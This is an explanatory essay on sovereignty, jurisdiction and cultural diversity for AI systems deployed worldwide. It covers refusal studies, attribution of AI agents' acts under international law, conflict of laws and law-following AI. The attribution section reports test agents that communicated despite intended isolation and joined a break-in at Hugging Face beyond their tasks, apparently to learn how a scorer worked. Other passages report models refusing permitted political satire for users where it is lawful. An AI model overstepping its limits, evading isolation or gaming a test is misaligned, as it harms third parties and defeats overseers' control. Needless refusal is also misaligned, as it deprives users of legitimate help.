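# Respecting National Sovereignty and Cultural Diversity in AI Systems Deployed Worldwide

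## Sovereignty, jurisdiction and cultural diversity: the basic ideas

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now offer the same systems in almost every country, although laws and people's values differ between countries. Respecting national sovereignty means leaving each state the authority that international law gives it over its own territory. Respecting cultural diversity means serving people whose languages, beliefs and customs differ, without treating one group's as the standard for everyone. The two aims are often compatible, but they conflict when a state uses its authority against the beliefs of people who live there.

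If a person asks a chatbot for a satirical limerick about the president of Turkey, the reply may be illegal in Turkey but lawful in Australia, which protects political speech strongly. Article 299 of Turkey's penal code makes insulting the president a crime punishable by up to four years in prison, according to Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan*. On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some content from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after the authorities complained that it insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, as Reuters reported in *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

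The person in Australia may also have trouble, as an experiment in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from an internet address in Australia. It asked them for limericks and protest flyers about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising authority. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of requests about the second. When asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, one model cited lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, even though Thai law did not govern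 the user.

The Board used only a few prompts, all in English, and developers have released newer models since. The refusals also don't consistently match the law. Taiwan protects speech well, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the countries that punish critics.

### Who stands behind the system

A globally deployed AI decision system makes or shapes choices, and people in many countries use it or are affected by it. Refusing to write a limerick is a small decision, and ranking families for food aid is a large one. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. At that scale, even small decisions add up, and a model that regularly refuses some kinds of request can have much the same effect as a rule.

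The law that applies depends largely on who runs the system. In the most familiar case, a company serves a model to users in a host state, which is a country where people use or are affected by an AI system whose developer comes from elsewhere. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and sets its intended behaviour. The company is subject to national laws, but international law does not bind it directly, as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to prevent and reduce harm to people's rights, but companies' commitments to them are voluntary and no international court can enforce them.

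A state may also use AI beyond its borders, for example by directing AI agents (systems that act on their own) to interfere in a foreign election. International law does bind the state in such cases. Just Security adds that a state arguably has a duty to take care over what others develop and deploy on its territory. A government may therefore have some responsibility for harm that a private company's agents do abroad.

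An international organisation can be in a different position again, because it may work inside a country with the government's permission. A UN agency might use a model to decide which households qualify for aid, or to warn of coming violence. The people it scores or warns may distrust or be hiding from the government that let the agency in. The organisation may also be only the deployer, and may have rented the model from a company in a third country. A deployer is whoever puts a model to use in a product, service or public function.

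### Sovereignty and non-intervention

Sovereignty is a state's supreme legal authority within its territory and its independence from other states. The arbitrator in the Island of Palmas case of 1928 emphasised independence, which he defined as the right to exercise the functions of a state in a given territory, to the exclusion of any other state. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, still gives this as the widely accepted definition. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024), by the European and Chinese lawyers van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, describes sovereignty as both a power to regulate what happens on a state's territory and a protection under international law from outside interference.

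The Charter of the United Nations builds on this idea. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, which means that states have equal rights and duties however unequal they are in wealth or power. Cambodia therefore has the same legal standing as the United States, although it has far less influence over what AI models do. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as writing poems, do not come close to breaching this rule.

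Article 2(7) gives the UN no authority under the Charter to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". It limits the UN itself, not how states act towards each other. It makes an exception for enforcement measures by the Security Council, which matters to the responsibility to protect, the 2005 UN commitment to shield populations from mass atrocities.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) sets out more fully the duty that states owe each other. It denies every state the right to intervene in another's internal or external affairs, and it forbids economic, political or other measures that coerce a state into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. Non-intervention here means that a state may not coerce another in matters the other is free to decide. Coercion is the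 difficult part of this definition. Criticism and mockery are not coercion merely because a government dislikes them, and lawyers still dispute how to tell when a digital act breaches sovereignty.

One model in the Oversight Board's experiment got this wrong. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, refused to produce a flyer against the Saudi government, and among its reasons it listed a possible breach of international norms on interference in sovereign states. But the duty falls on states. A private person in Australia who wants a flyer is not a state coercing Saudi Arabia. (A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what caused the refusal, as the Board warns, though a user might well believe them.)

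### Making, judging and enforcing rules

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, decide competing claims or secure compliance. Lawyers call these powers prescriptive, adjudicative and enforcement jurisdiction (Kamminga, 2020, *Extraterritoriality*). Van Benthem and colleagues include adjudicative jurisdiction in the other two, but it is useful to treat it separately.

The Grok case involved all three kinds of jurisdiction. Turkey made the rule, in Article 299. A criminal court in Ankara then applied it to Grok's output. *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz put the number of posts at about 50. Finally, the telecommunications regulator carried out the court's order.

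The distinction matters most when a state acts outside its borders. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France and Turkey disputed whether a Turkish court could try a French national over a collision on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Kamminga treats this as settled law for enforcement. The reason is as much practical as formal, because police who make arrests or seize computers in another country displace the authority of the state that governs there.

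Making rules about conduct abroad is less intrusive than enforcing them there, and international law gives states more room for it. The *Lotus* court spoke of a wide measure of discretion. Today a state needs a sufficient connection to the foreign conduct, and other states object when it stretches that connection too far. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, covers companies that process EU residents' personal data wherever those companies are, but European officials still need American consent to search a server hall in Texas. *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes a British case in which the Court of Appeal in 2010 upheld the convictions of two UK residents for racially inflammatory material on a website hosted on an American server. British law covered the material, and the authorities could enforce it against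 the two people without needing access to the server.

The refusals in Australia look odd because Thailand has no power to enforce its lèse-majesté law there. If a model refuses to mock the Thai king for users in Australia, the Thai restriction has an effect there anyway. The Oversight Board calls this possible "censorship-by-proxy", and the term is fair whether or not anyone intended the result.

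### Cultural diversity, law and the wishes of governments

Cultural diversity is the variety of languages, beliefs, customs and moral judgements among human groups, both within and between countries. Under the UN General Assembly's declaration, every state has the right to choose its cultural system without interference by another state, and all peoples have the right to pursue their own cultural development. These rights can conflict when a government chooses a culture for people who already have a different one.

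National borders are a crude way to group people by values, as India shows. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, ask who should decide what is acceptable in a country this diverse, where the central government runs AI policy but state governments and regional institutions are often responsible for cultural and linguistic questions. They also doubt that building a model at home settles the matter, since the model may learn from text full of other countries' norms. AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI systems, data and computing it depends on, therefore does not guarantee that a model reflects the people who live there.

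A developer who promises to "respect local norms" could mean the state's law, its government's wishes or its people's values. The law is the easiest to look up, but it can mislead. Defamation is still a crime in 160 countries, according to a UNESCO count cited by the Oversight Board, but many of them do not actively enforce such laws. A model that followed only the written law would refuse satire that the government tolerates. Officials may also press a company informally to remove material that no law forbids. A state's laws can also conflict with its treaty commitments. The UN Human Rights Committee regards laws that penalise criticism of authority as incompatible with the main treaty on civil and political rights, which many states with such laws have joined.

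People's values are harder to find out, because people in one country disagree. Some Thais would find a limerick about the king deeply offensive, and others would want to write one. A model that declines to write it out of respect for Thai culture sides with those who are offended, whom the police also support. The dissenters are evidence that a government's wishes may differ from its people's values. Even an elected government and a popular law may express what most citizens believe but leave out the values of a religious or linguistic minority, and asking the majority would not reveal them.

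### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and it picks up attitudes and omissions that are common there. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, on examples and ratings of good answers, which shapes how it responds and what it refuses. Many developers guide this work with a model specification, sometimes called a constitution, which states how they intend their models to behave, though the trained model may not behave that way. The deployer can then add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Separate filters may also check the request or the answer and block it.

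These layers differ in how widely they apply. A company can turn on a filter in Turkey and leave it off in Australia, but a habit from training is present wherever the model is used, including in products that other firms build on it, and those firms may find it hard to remove. The Oversight Board turned off the cloud providers' optional content filters and gave every model the same system prompt, telling it to be helpful and follow instructions exactly, but still found the gap between countries. Training is therefore the more likely source, although the Board could not tell whether the cause was the training text, the later shaping of behaviour or a deliberate restriction.

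### Deference and foreign rule

A developer could decide always to defer to the host state, on the grounds that the company has no mandate from the country's citizens and that the user is the one who goes to prison if a flyer leads to a prosecution. When models in the Oversight Board's experiment advised against joining protests in restrictive countries, they often cited safety and legal risk rather than approval of the government. But if a government jails its critics, a system that defers to it would also refuse to help them, and so become an instrument of repression. The danger is real. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a study of government censorship as a source of bias, Pan and Xu found substantially higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in models from elsewhere.

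The opposite policy is to override local authority whenever the developer thinks it unjust. Some governments deserve no deference on some questions, but the people making that judgement would be employees of a foreign company, whom people in the host state did not elect and cannot remove. Even if the employees' values were good, this would still be a kind of foreign rule over what a population can read, write and ask.

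A single model can both refuse to help with a political protest and advise against supporting political leaders and institutions. Llama 4 Maverick, from the American company Meta, refused all five of the Oversight Board's requests for a protest flyer against President Xi Jinping. The Board also asked it whether a person should support the leaders and institutions of the restrictive countries, including China's Communist Party. Whenever the model answered, its answer was no.

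## When an AI system's act breaches another state's sovereignty

If Llama 4 Maverick had written the flyer against Xi Jinping, Meta would not have breached China's sovereignty, because the duty to respect sovereignty falls on states and Meta is a company. Most complaints about foreign chatbots fail for this reason, even when the content is illegal under local law.

To prove a breach, a lawyer has to show that the act is attributable to a state, and then establish what the system did and where. If the host state did not consent, the lawyer still has to identify the rule that the act broke.

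### Whose act it was

Lawyers call this step attribution. The usual starting point is the set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under these articles a state is responsible for its organs, such as its army, police and ministries, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. It is also responsible for private people and companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021), the UK government accepts the same rules for cyber operations.

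A state's control over a private group is hard to prove. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that this support was unlawful. But it refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States without proof that American officials had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a government does not become responsible for an AI company's agents just by giving the company contracts or subsidies, but it does if it orders the company to carry out an operation.

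When an army uses a commercial model, attribution is easy. Journalists have reported two such cases across borders, both involving Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the US military used Claude during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, not only in preparing for it. Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, and Anthropic would not say whether the military had used it. In the attack on Iran, according to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Olson and Fortune (2026) both relied on the *Wall Street Journal*, so their reports are not independent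 confirmations.

The reports are credible evidence that the military used Claude, but weak evidence of what Claude contributed. This hardly matters for attribution, because the United States is responsible for what its forces did in Caracas whether or not they used Claude. Whether the raid was lawful depends on the rules on the use of force.

The case of a private actor is very different. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with each other although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer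 worked.

OpenAI was running its own experiment, so unless a government was directing it, the break-in did not breach any state's sovereignty, wherever the servers were. It could still be a crime or grounds for a lawsuit under national law. Not every lawyer would agree, since CCDCOE records a dispute over whether non-state actors can violate territorial sovereignty on their own. The African Union's position, reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, is that only an act attributable to a state can violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention.

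### Do autonomous agents leave a gap?

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with companies and civil society. Its *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists weak enforcement and unclear liability among the gaps in global governance. Writing in Just Security, its staff argue that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. They add that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, but agents may act unpredictably.

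This seems too strong for agents that a state runs itself. If an official launches an agent, the official is the organ of the state and the agent is a tool, like a missile or malware. A state is still responsible when a soldier disobeys orders, and it would be strange if it weren't responsible when its software departs from its instructions.

An AI system's unpredictability matters more in deciding which rule the state broke. The African Union defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will. If a state's AI agent shuts down a foreign hospital's computers by accident, nobody designed that result, so it may not count as coercion. The accident could still break a rule against unauthorised entry, because that rule doesn't depend on purpose in the same way.

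Responsibility is harder to assign when a state hires a company for a lawful job and the company's AI agent does something else. The International Law Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct that was incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. If a government pays for a survey of a foreign ministry's public websites and the agent breaks into the ministry's email, lawyers could argue either that the break-in was incidental to the survey or that it clearly went beyond it.

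The gap is real for purely private agents, and the main rule that might fill it is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that others do not use its territory to harm other states. This rule comes from the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court inferred that knowledge from the evidence and did not presume it merely because Albania controlled the waters.

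The African Union's common position extends this duty to cyberspace. Under that position, a state that knows, or should have known, of a wrongful operation from its territory must take the feasible measures within its means, but it does not have to guarantee success. The UK government does not consider the duty binding in cyberspace. It notes that states have endorsed the idea only as a voluntary norm, and it sees too little state practice to establish a customary rule (one that arises from what states do and accept as law) specific to cyberspace.

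Even on the African Union's view, the duty would have done little to protect Hugging Face. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July, began the attack on 11 July and were winding down by 12 July, which left the American authorities very little time to learn of it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the incident a "canonical event for frontier AI", so a government would have a weaker excuse if a company now repeated the experiment without better safeguards. But the government might still not know about a particular attack, even if it knew that agents could carry one out.

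The African Union's wording also creates a problem. It describes due diligence as a duty to stop internationally wrongful acts, and says that non-state actors often commit them, but elsewhere it says that only states' acts can violate sovereignty. A private agent's break-in may therefore fall outside the duty, unless it infringes some other right of the host state.

### Whose consent counts

A state that validly consents to an act cannot claim that the act wronged it, as long as the other side stays within what was agreed. If a ministry invites a foreign agency to test its servers with an AI agent, the entry is lawful, but the consent does not extend to reading diplomatic files outside the agreement.

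This consent is the government's to give, and the people affected may know nothing about it. For example, in a case that did not involve AI, the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees from 2018. The refugees had fled crimes against humanity and acts of genocide in Myanmar. Bangladesh gave them the identity cards they needed to obtain aid. It then sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021).

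Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees. All but one said UNHCR staff told them to register to get aid but did not mention sharing data with Myanmar. The other said an officer asked his permission, but he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Another man found that someone had ticked "yes" to data-sharing on his receipt without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one later learned that they were on lists of people Myanmar had verified for return, and went into hiding in other camps.

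UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. In its reply of 10 May 2021, it said it had explained all the purposes of the exercise, obtained consent, and put no Rohingya at risk. It also said refugees could get the card without agreeing to share their data with Myanmar. Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings.

Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many of the hundreds of thousands of refugees understood what they were agreeing to. But some of the evidence against UNHCR comes from its own staff rather than the interviews. They acknowledged that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them and had not carried out the full impact assessment that the agency's policy requires.

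None of this infringed Bangladesh's sovereignty. Bangladesh had asked for the joint exercise and signed a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR. Myanmar was receiving the data and had no complaint. If an agency wanted to score the same families with an AI model, the host government's permission would determine only whether the agency could work there. UNHCR's standard for individual consent is stricter, requiring that people understand the consequences and be able to refuse without losing anything.

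### Coercion and matters reserved to the state

If a state did the act without consent, the most widely accepted rule for judging it is the ban on intervention. The leading statement of that rule is in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The Court said that the matters a state is free to decide include its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. It found coercion particularly obvious where a state uses force, directly or by supporting armed groups.

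Both elements of the rule, free choice and coercion, have limits. A state that has accepted treaty obligations on a subject, including human rights, is no longer entirely free to make its own choices on it. Not all pressure is coercion. The Court did not treat American cuts in aid and trade as prohibited intervention against Nicaragua. A government could rely on that precedent if it stopped its companies from supplying an AI service abroad, but not if it sabotaged the service.

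Some lawyers define coercion narrowly, as forcing a state to act or preventing it from acting. *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech by Braverman, then Britain's Attorney General, argues for a wider definition that includes depriving a state of control over matters it may decide freely. Under this definition, a state that disables another's hospital computers may be coercing it even without demanding anything. The African Union also defines coercion broadly, so that threats and failed attempts can qualify. New Zealand told other governments that the point at which a cyber operation becomes coercive is still "less settled", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

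### Enforcing the law abroad

A state can also breach international law without coercing anyone, by exercising its power on foreign soil. In the *Lotus* case, Turkey arrested and tried a French officer when his ship reached Constantinople after the collision, and the court found that this did not break international law. But the same judgment bans enforcement abroad, so Turkey could not have sent police to France to fetch him.

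An AI agent can breach another state's sovereignty without anyone entering that state. For example, police might instruct an agent to log into a server abroad and delete a criminal gang's data. The African Union considers this unlawful even if the gang attacked the police's country first and the deletion harms no one else.

### Whether sovereignty is itself a rule

Most hostile cyber operations are neither coercive nor attempts to enforce the law. States disagree about whether these operations are unlawful when they only infringe the target's sovereignty.

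The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by an international group of experts, treats sovereignty as a rule that a state can break. Under Rule 4, the experts consider how far an operation infringed a state's territorial integrity and whether it interfered with inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017) argues that such a rule is needed in practice because operations seldom reach the thresholds of the other rules, so the vast majority of hostile ones would violate none of them. *Corfu Channel* also supports treating sovereignty as a rule. After the explosions, the Royal Navy went back to sweep the mines without Albania's consent, and the Court declared that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

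Since 2018, Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyberspace. It argues that any prohibition needs a clear basis in custom or treaty, and that the general concept of sovereignty provides none beyond the ban on intervention. Braverman added that states should protect ordinary cyber activity, which crosses borders millions of times a second. Self-interest also plays a part. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* links some states' reluctance to accept such a rule to the greater freedom they would have without it to pursue national security aims, and Britain has a National Cyber Force that can conduct offensive operations.

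Most states have rejected Britain's position, according to Lawfare. Britain is right that a customary rule needs evidence, but that evidence has been accumulating. States that accept the rule still disagree about how much harm, if any, a breach requires. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls the two main views "pure" and "relative" sovereignty. On the pure view, entering a computer system without permission is enough, while the relative view requires some harm, such as damage or loss of function. Until early 2024, most states that had taken a position, including the United States and Germany, held the relative view, and only France, Iran and Switzerland held the pure one.

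The African Union then adopted the pure view on behalf of its 55 members. Under its common position, unauthorised access by a state breaches sovereignty whether or not it causes harm. The main reason given is that states' technical abilities differ so much that a rule tolerating some intrusions would mostly benefit the powerful. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court had rejected Britain's defence of its minesweeping on similar grounds.

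Later statements have not resolved the disagreement. Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports New Zealand's 2025 position that sovereignty does not prohibit every unauthorised intrusion. Thailand affirmed that sovereignty applies in full. By the UN meeting in 2026, more than 100 states had published positions, individually or through a regional body. According to the UN transcript, Britain referred to its earlier statements, and Israel warned against assuming that rules made for physical territory apply to data. The African Group reaffirmed the common position but said each state keeps the right to state its own view, and South Africa said its view was still developing. The figure of 55 may therefore overstate how firmly each African government is committed. A group of 33 states led by Switzerland listed sovereignty and intervention among the topics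 that still need discussion.

### Three acts by an AI agent

Suppose a state's intelligence service runs an AI agent, or directs a company to run one, and the host state has not consented. The table gives the likely verdict on three things the agent might do. In the last row, a private company runs the agent without state direction.

| Rule | Copying files from a foreign ministry's server | Sending covert election messages abroad | Answering a foreign citizen's question |
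|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention | No breach, unless the state uses the access to coerce | Disputed; a breach if coercive | No breach |
| Ban on enforcement abroad | Breach if it is a police search or seizure | No breach | No breach |
| Sovereignty, pure view | Breach on entry | Probably no breach without unauthorised access | No breach |
| Sovereignty, relative view | No breach without sufficient harm or disruption | Disputed | No breach |
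| Sovereignty, British view | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Due diligence, private operator | Possible breach if the state knew and did nothing; Britain denies a binding rule | Same, if the messages violate the host state's rights | Nothing to prevent |

Copying data from the ministry's server is the clearest example of the dispute over sovereignty. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) explains that the African Union considers spying on data stored in a state's territory a violation even if it causes no harm. Braverman, by contrast, treated routine information-gathering as a legitimate part of international relations. The answer changes if the agent does more than copy data. The Czech Republic's list of violations, which appears in the Cyber Law Toolkit, includes interference with data that significantly disrupts essential government functions,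 so deleting the ministry's visa records could qualify.

The server's location also affects which state has a claim. If the ministry rents a server in Ireland, entry alone violates Ireland's sovereignty under the pure view. Under the African Union's position, the ministry's own state would have a claim if the operation also affected that state's territory, such as by stopping its systems from working.

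Election messages are the hardest of the three. How a country chooses its government is clearly a matter reserved to it, but persuasion does not become coercion merely because the sender hides who they are. Braverman gave changing the count and preventing voter registration as examples of unlawful interference, but she also said that all states are free to express views about other countries' political processes. An agent that poses as thousands of local voters to praise a candidate falls between the two. If it tells people the wrong polling day, the case for calling it coercion is much stronger, because it stops them from voting instead of trying to change their minds. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 01* notes that states have not agreed on the criteria or threshold for deciding when remote operations like this breach sovereignty. Just Security's example of using agents "to interfere in democratic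 processes abroad" therefore covers some acts that are clearly unlawful and others that are not.

Answering a question doesn't break any of these rules, even if a government runs the chatbot and the answer is rude about the user's president. The user asked for the answer, the chatbot didn't enter anyone's computer without permission, and the user's state remains free to decide its own affairs. Portugal reminded the 2026 UN meeting that the right to receive information applies regardless of frontiers. The answer may still be illegal where the user lives, as a Turkish court found some of Grok's posts to be, but its legality depends on which country's law applies.

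## How a system determines which country's law applies

A developer that wants its chatbot to obey the law in both Turkey and Australia needs a way to determine which country's law applies to each request. Courts face a similar problem when a dispute involves several countries, and lawyers call the rules for solving it conflict of laws. Courts look for connecting factors, facts that tie a case to a place, such as where a person lives or where an injury happened.

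Most of these rules are for private disputes, such as those over contracts or divorces. A French judge can decide a contract claim under German law if the facts connect the claim to Germany. A French criminal court, however, generally applies only French criminal law and decides whether that law covers the act. Several countries' criminal laws can therefore cover the same chatbot answer, and no general rule determines which takes precedence, so there is sometimes no single applicable law for a system to find.

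### From a request to a rule

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems that comply with the law. It lists connecting factors that a system might use to determine which country's law applies: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. The paper doesn't rank these factors, and it notes that the choice among them depends partly on the kind of decision.

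Suppose a landlord on holiday in Spain asks an AI agent to write a notice ending the tenancy of a flat in Toronto. The agent first has to identify the places involved. Kolt and colleagues suggest using real-time location data, information about the user or deployer, and any agreement that names a jurisdiction. In this case, the landlord's phone is in Spain, but the request is about a flat in Toronto.

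The agent then has to choose between them. Courts generally apply the law of the place where a building stands, so the holiday is irrelevant and the law of Ontario governs. ("Canada" would be too coarse an answer, since tenancy law there is provincial.)

Next, the system has to retrieve the rule. Kolt and colleagues propose a regularly updated legal database for each jurisdiction, which is safer than relying on what the model learned in training. They also suggest putting jurisdictional rules in the system prompt. For example, a deployer could tell the agent always to apply the law of the property's location to tenancies.

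The agent can then write the notice, refuse because the landlord has no lawful ground, or ask where the flat is if it still can't tell. Finally, it has to limit the effect to the right territory. If Ontario bans a clause that Spain allows, the agent should leave the clause out of Ontario notices only. Filters suit this step because a company can switch them on country by country.

Kolt and colleagues also ask who is authorised to choose the jurisdiction, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. Legislators decide how far they want their statutes to extend, and courts settle disputed cases, but usually long after the event. An agent has to answer in seconds, so the developer or deployer often decides by default. Users have the least say. The parties to a contract can often choose the law that governs it, but nobody can opt out of criminal law by contract. If a developer's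 terms of service name California law, that clause covers little beyond the developer's disputes with the user.

### Satire about Thailand's king

A Thai citizen living in Australia asks an American company's model, running on servers in Germany, to write satire about the king of Thailand. Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code sets a prison sentence of three to fifteen years for anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king. Section 7 lets Thai courts punish the offence even when someone commits it abroad. Thai law therefore formally extends to the user in Australia, although Australia has no reason to enforce it there.

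| Connecting factor | Country it points to | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| User's location | Australia | Write the satire |
| User's nationality | Thailand | Refuse, or warn of prosecution |
| Server | Germany | Write it; before 2018, German law on insulting foreign heads of state could have applied |
| Developer | United States | Write it; the constitution protects such speech |
| Deployer | Wherever the firm offering the product is based | Write it if the firm is Australian; perhaps refuse if it is Thai |
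| Affected third party | Thailand, if the king or Thai readers count as affected | Refuse, or keep the satire from users in Thailand |

The user's location is the best guide here, because Australia governs what this person does from day to day. The server's location is the worst, because a cloud company may move the work from Germany to Finland overnight to save electricity, without the user knowing or caring.

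A user's nationality matters to their safety, but it should not decide whether the model writes the satire. In 2011 Thai police arrested Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American visiting the country, because he had posted translated parts of a banned biography of the king while living in Colorado. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, but he received a royal pardon in 2012. If the user in Sydney mentions being Thai, a useful answer would include the satire and a short warning about publishing it before a trip home. The system shouldn't assume that someone is Thai because they write in Thai.

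If the same user were in Bangkok, most of the factors would point to Thailand, and the developer would have to decide whether to comply with the restriction based on human rights law.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break the law even when the person or body they work for orders it. For instance, a police department's agent would refuse to hack a journalist's phone without a warrant, however the request was worded. The law would place duties directly on the agents. Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, because an agent could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

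O'Keefe and colleagues want the agents to follow a broad set of laws, but not every law. The set would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and they point out that avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking. They leave the exact list open. Selecting laws by importance works well within one country but gives odd results across borders. For example, a Thai lawyer could reasonably call lèse-majesté core law, because the offence is in the criminal code, among the offences against the security of the kingdom, and the constitution also forbids anyone to accuse the king.

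When the law is unclear, an agent could predict how a court would rule. American federal courts do something similar when they apply a state's law to a question its courts haven't settled, estimating what that state's highest court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent must not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, and that some rules binding a government seldom come before any court. An agent could also predict how a foreign court would rule, but it would first need to know which court's ruling to predict.

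Supporters of the proposal argue that law is a more legitimate guide than a company's own values because elected lawmakers enact it in public. Kolt and colleagues limit this argument to democracies governed by the rule of law. The argument is strong there, but it gives a developer little reason to obey a military government's decrees. Whether a system should ever disobey such decrees is a separate question about intervention.

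Strict obedience to the law can be a problem even in a democracy. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants compared it to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. Automated compliance could also give force to laws that the authorities seldom apply, such as the dormant criminal defamation laws in many countries.

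Power could also become concentrated in a single court. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one American trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a law, and they suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes. Similarly, one country's court could change what people in every country can see or do. Courts have faced this problem on the internet since 2000.

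### How far court orders have reached

In *LICRA v Yahoo*, two French groups sued Yahoo because its American auction site let people in France view Nazi memorabilia, which French law banned displaying. A Paris court ordered Yahoo to block access from France. Yahoo said it could not tell where its visitors were. Three experts told the court that internet addresses would identify about 70% of French users, and that asking users to declare their nationality could raise the figure to nearly 90%. In November 2000 the court gave Yahoo three months to comply and set a fine of 100,000 francs for each day of delay beyond that.

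The order covered only access from France. Yahoo soon banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the order was the reason.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Google v Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a technology company, accused a former distributor of passing off Equustek's products as its own and selling them online. Google removed hundreds of the distributor's pages from its Canadian search site, but the distributor kept moving its content to new pages. The court voted seven to two to uphold an order that Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. The majority thought an order limited to Canada would do little good because most of the sales were outside the country.

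The court told Google that it could ask for a change if the order made it break another country's law. Later that year, a California court held that Google did not have to comply in the United States. Google took this ruling back to Canada and lost. A company's legal duties conflict only when one country requires what another forbids, and American law permitted Google to show the results but did not require it to, so Google could follow the Canadian order without breaking American law.

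The EU's Court of Justice then issued two decisions in 2019. The first, *Google v CNIL*, concerned the right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for one's name. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove them worldwide. The court held that EU law requires removal from the versions of the search engine for all member states, along with measures that at least seriously discourage users in the EU from finding the links on other versions. The court said EU law doesn't require worldwide removal, but doesn't forbid a national authority from ordering it.

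In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that insulted her, which Facebook had blocked only in Austria. The Court of Justice held that the EU's e-commerce directive lets a national court order the worldwide removal of such a post and others with equivalent content, within the limits of international law. It did not order worldwide removal itself.

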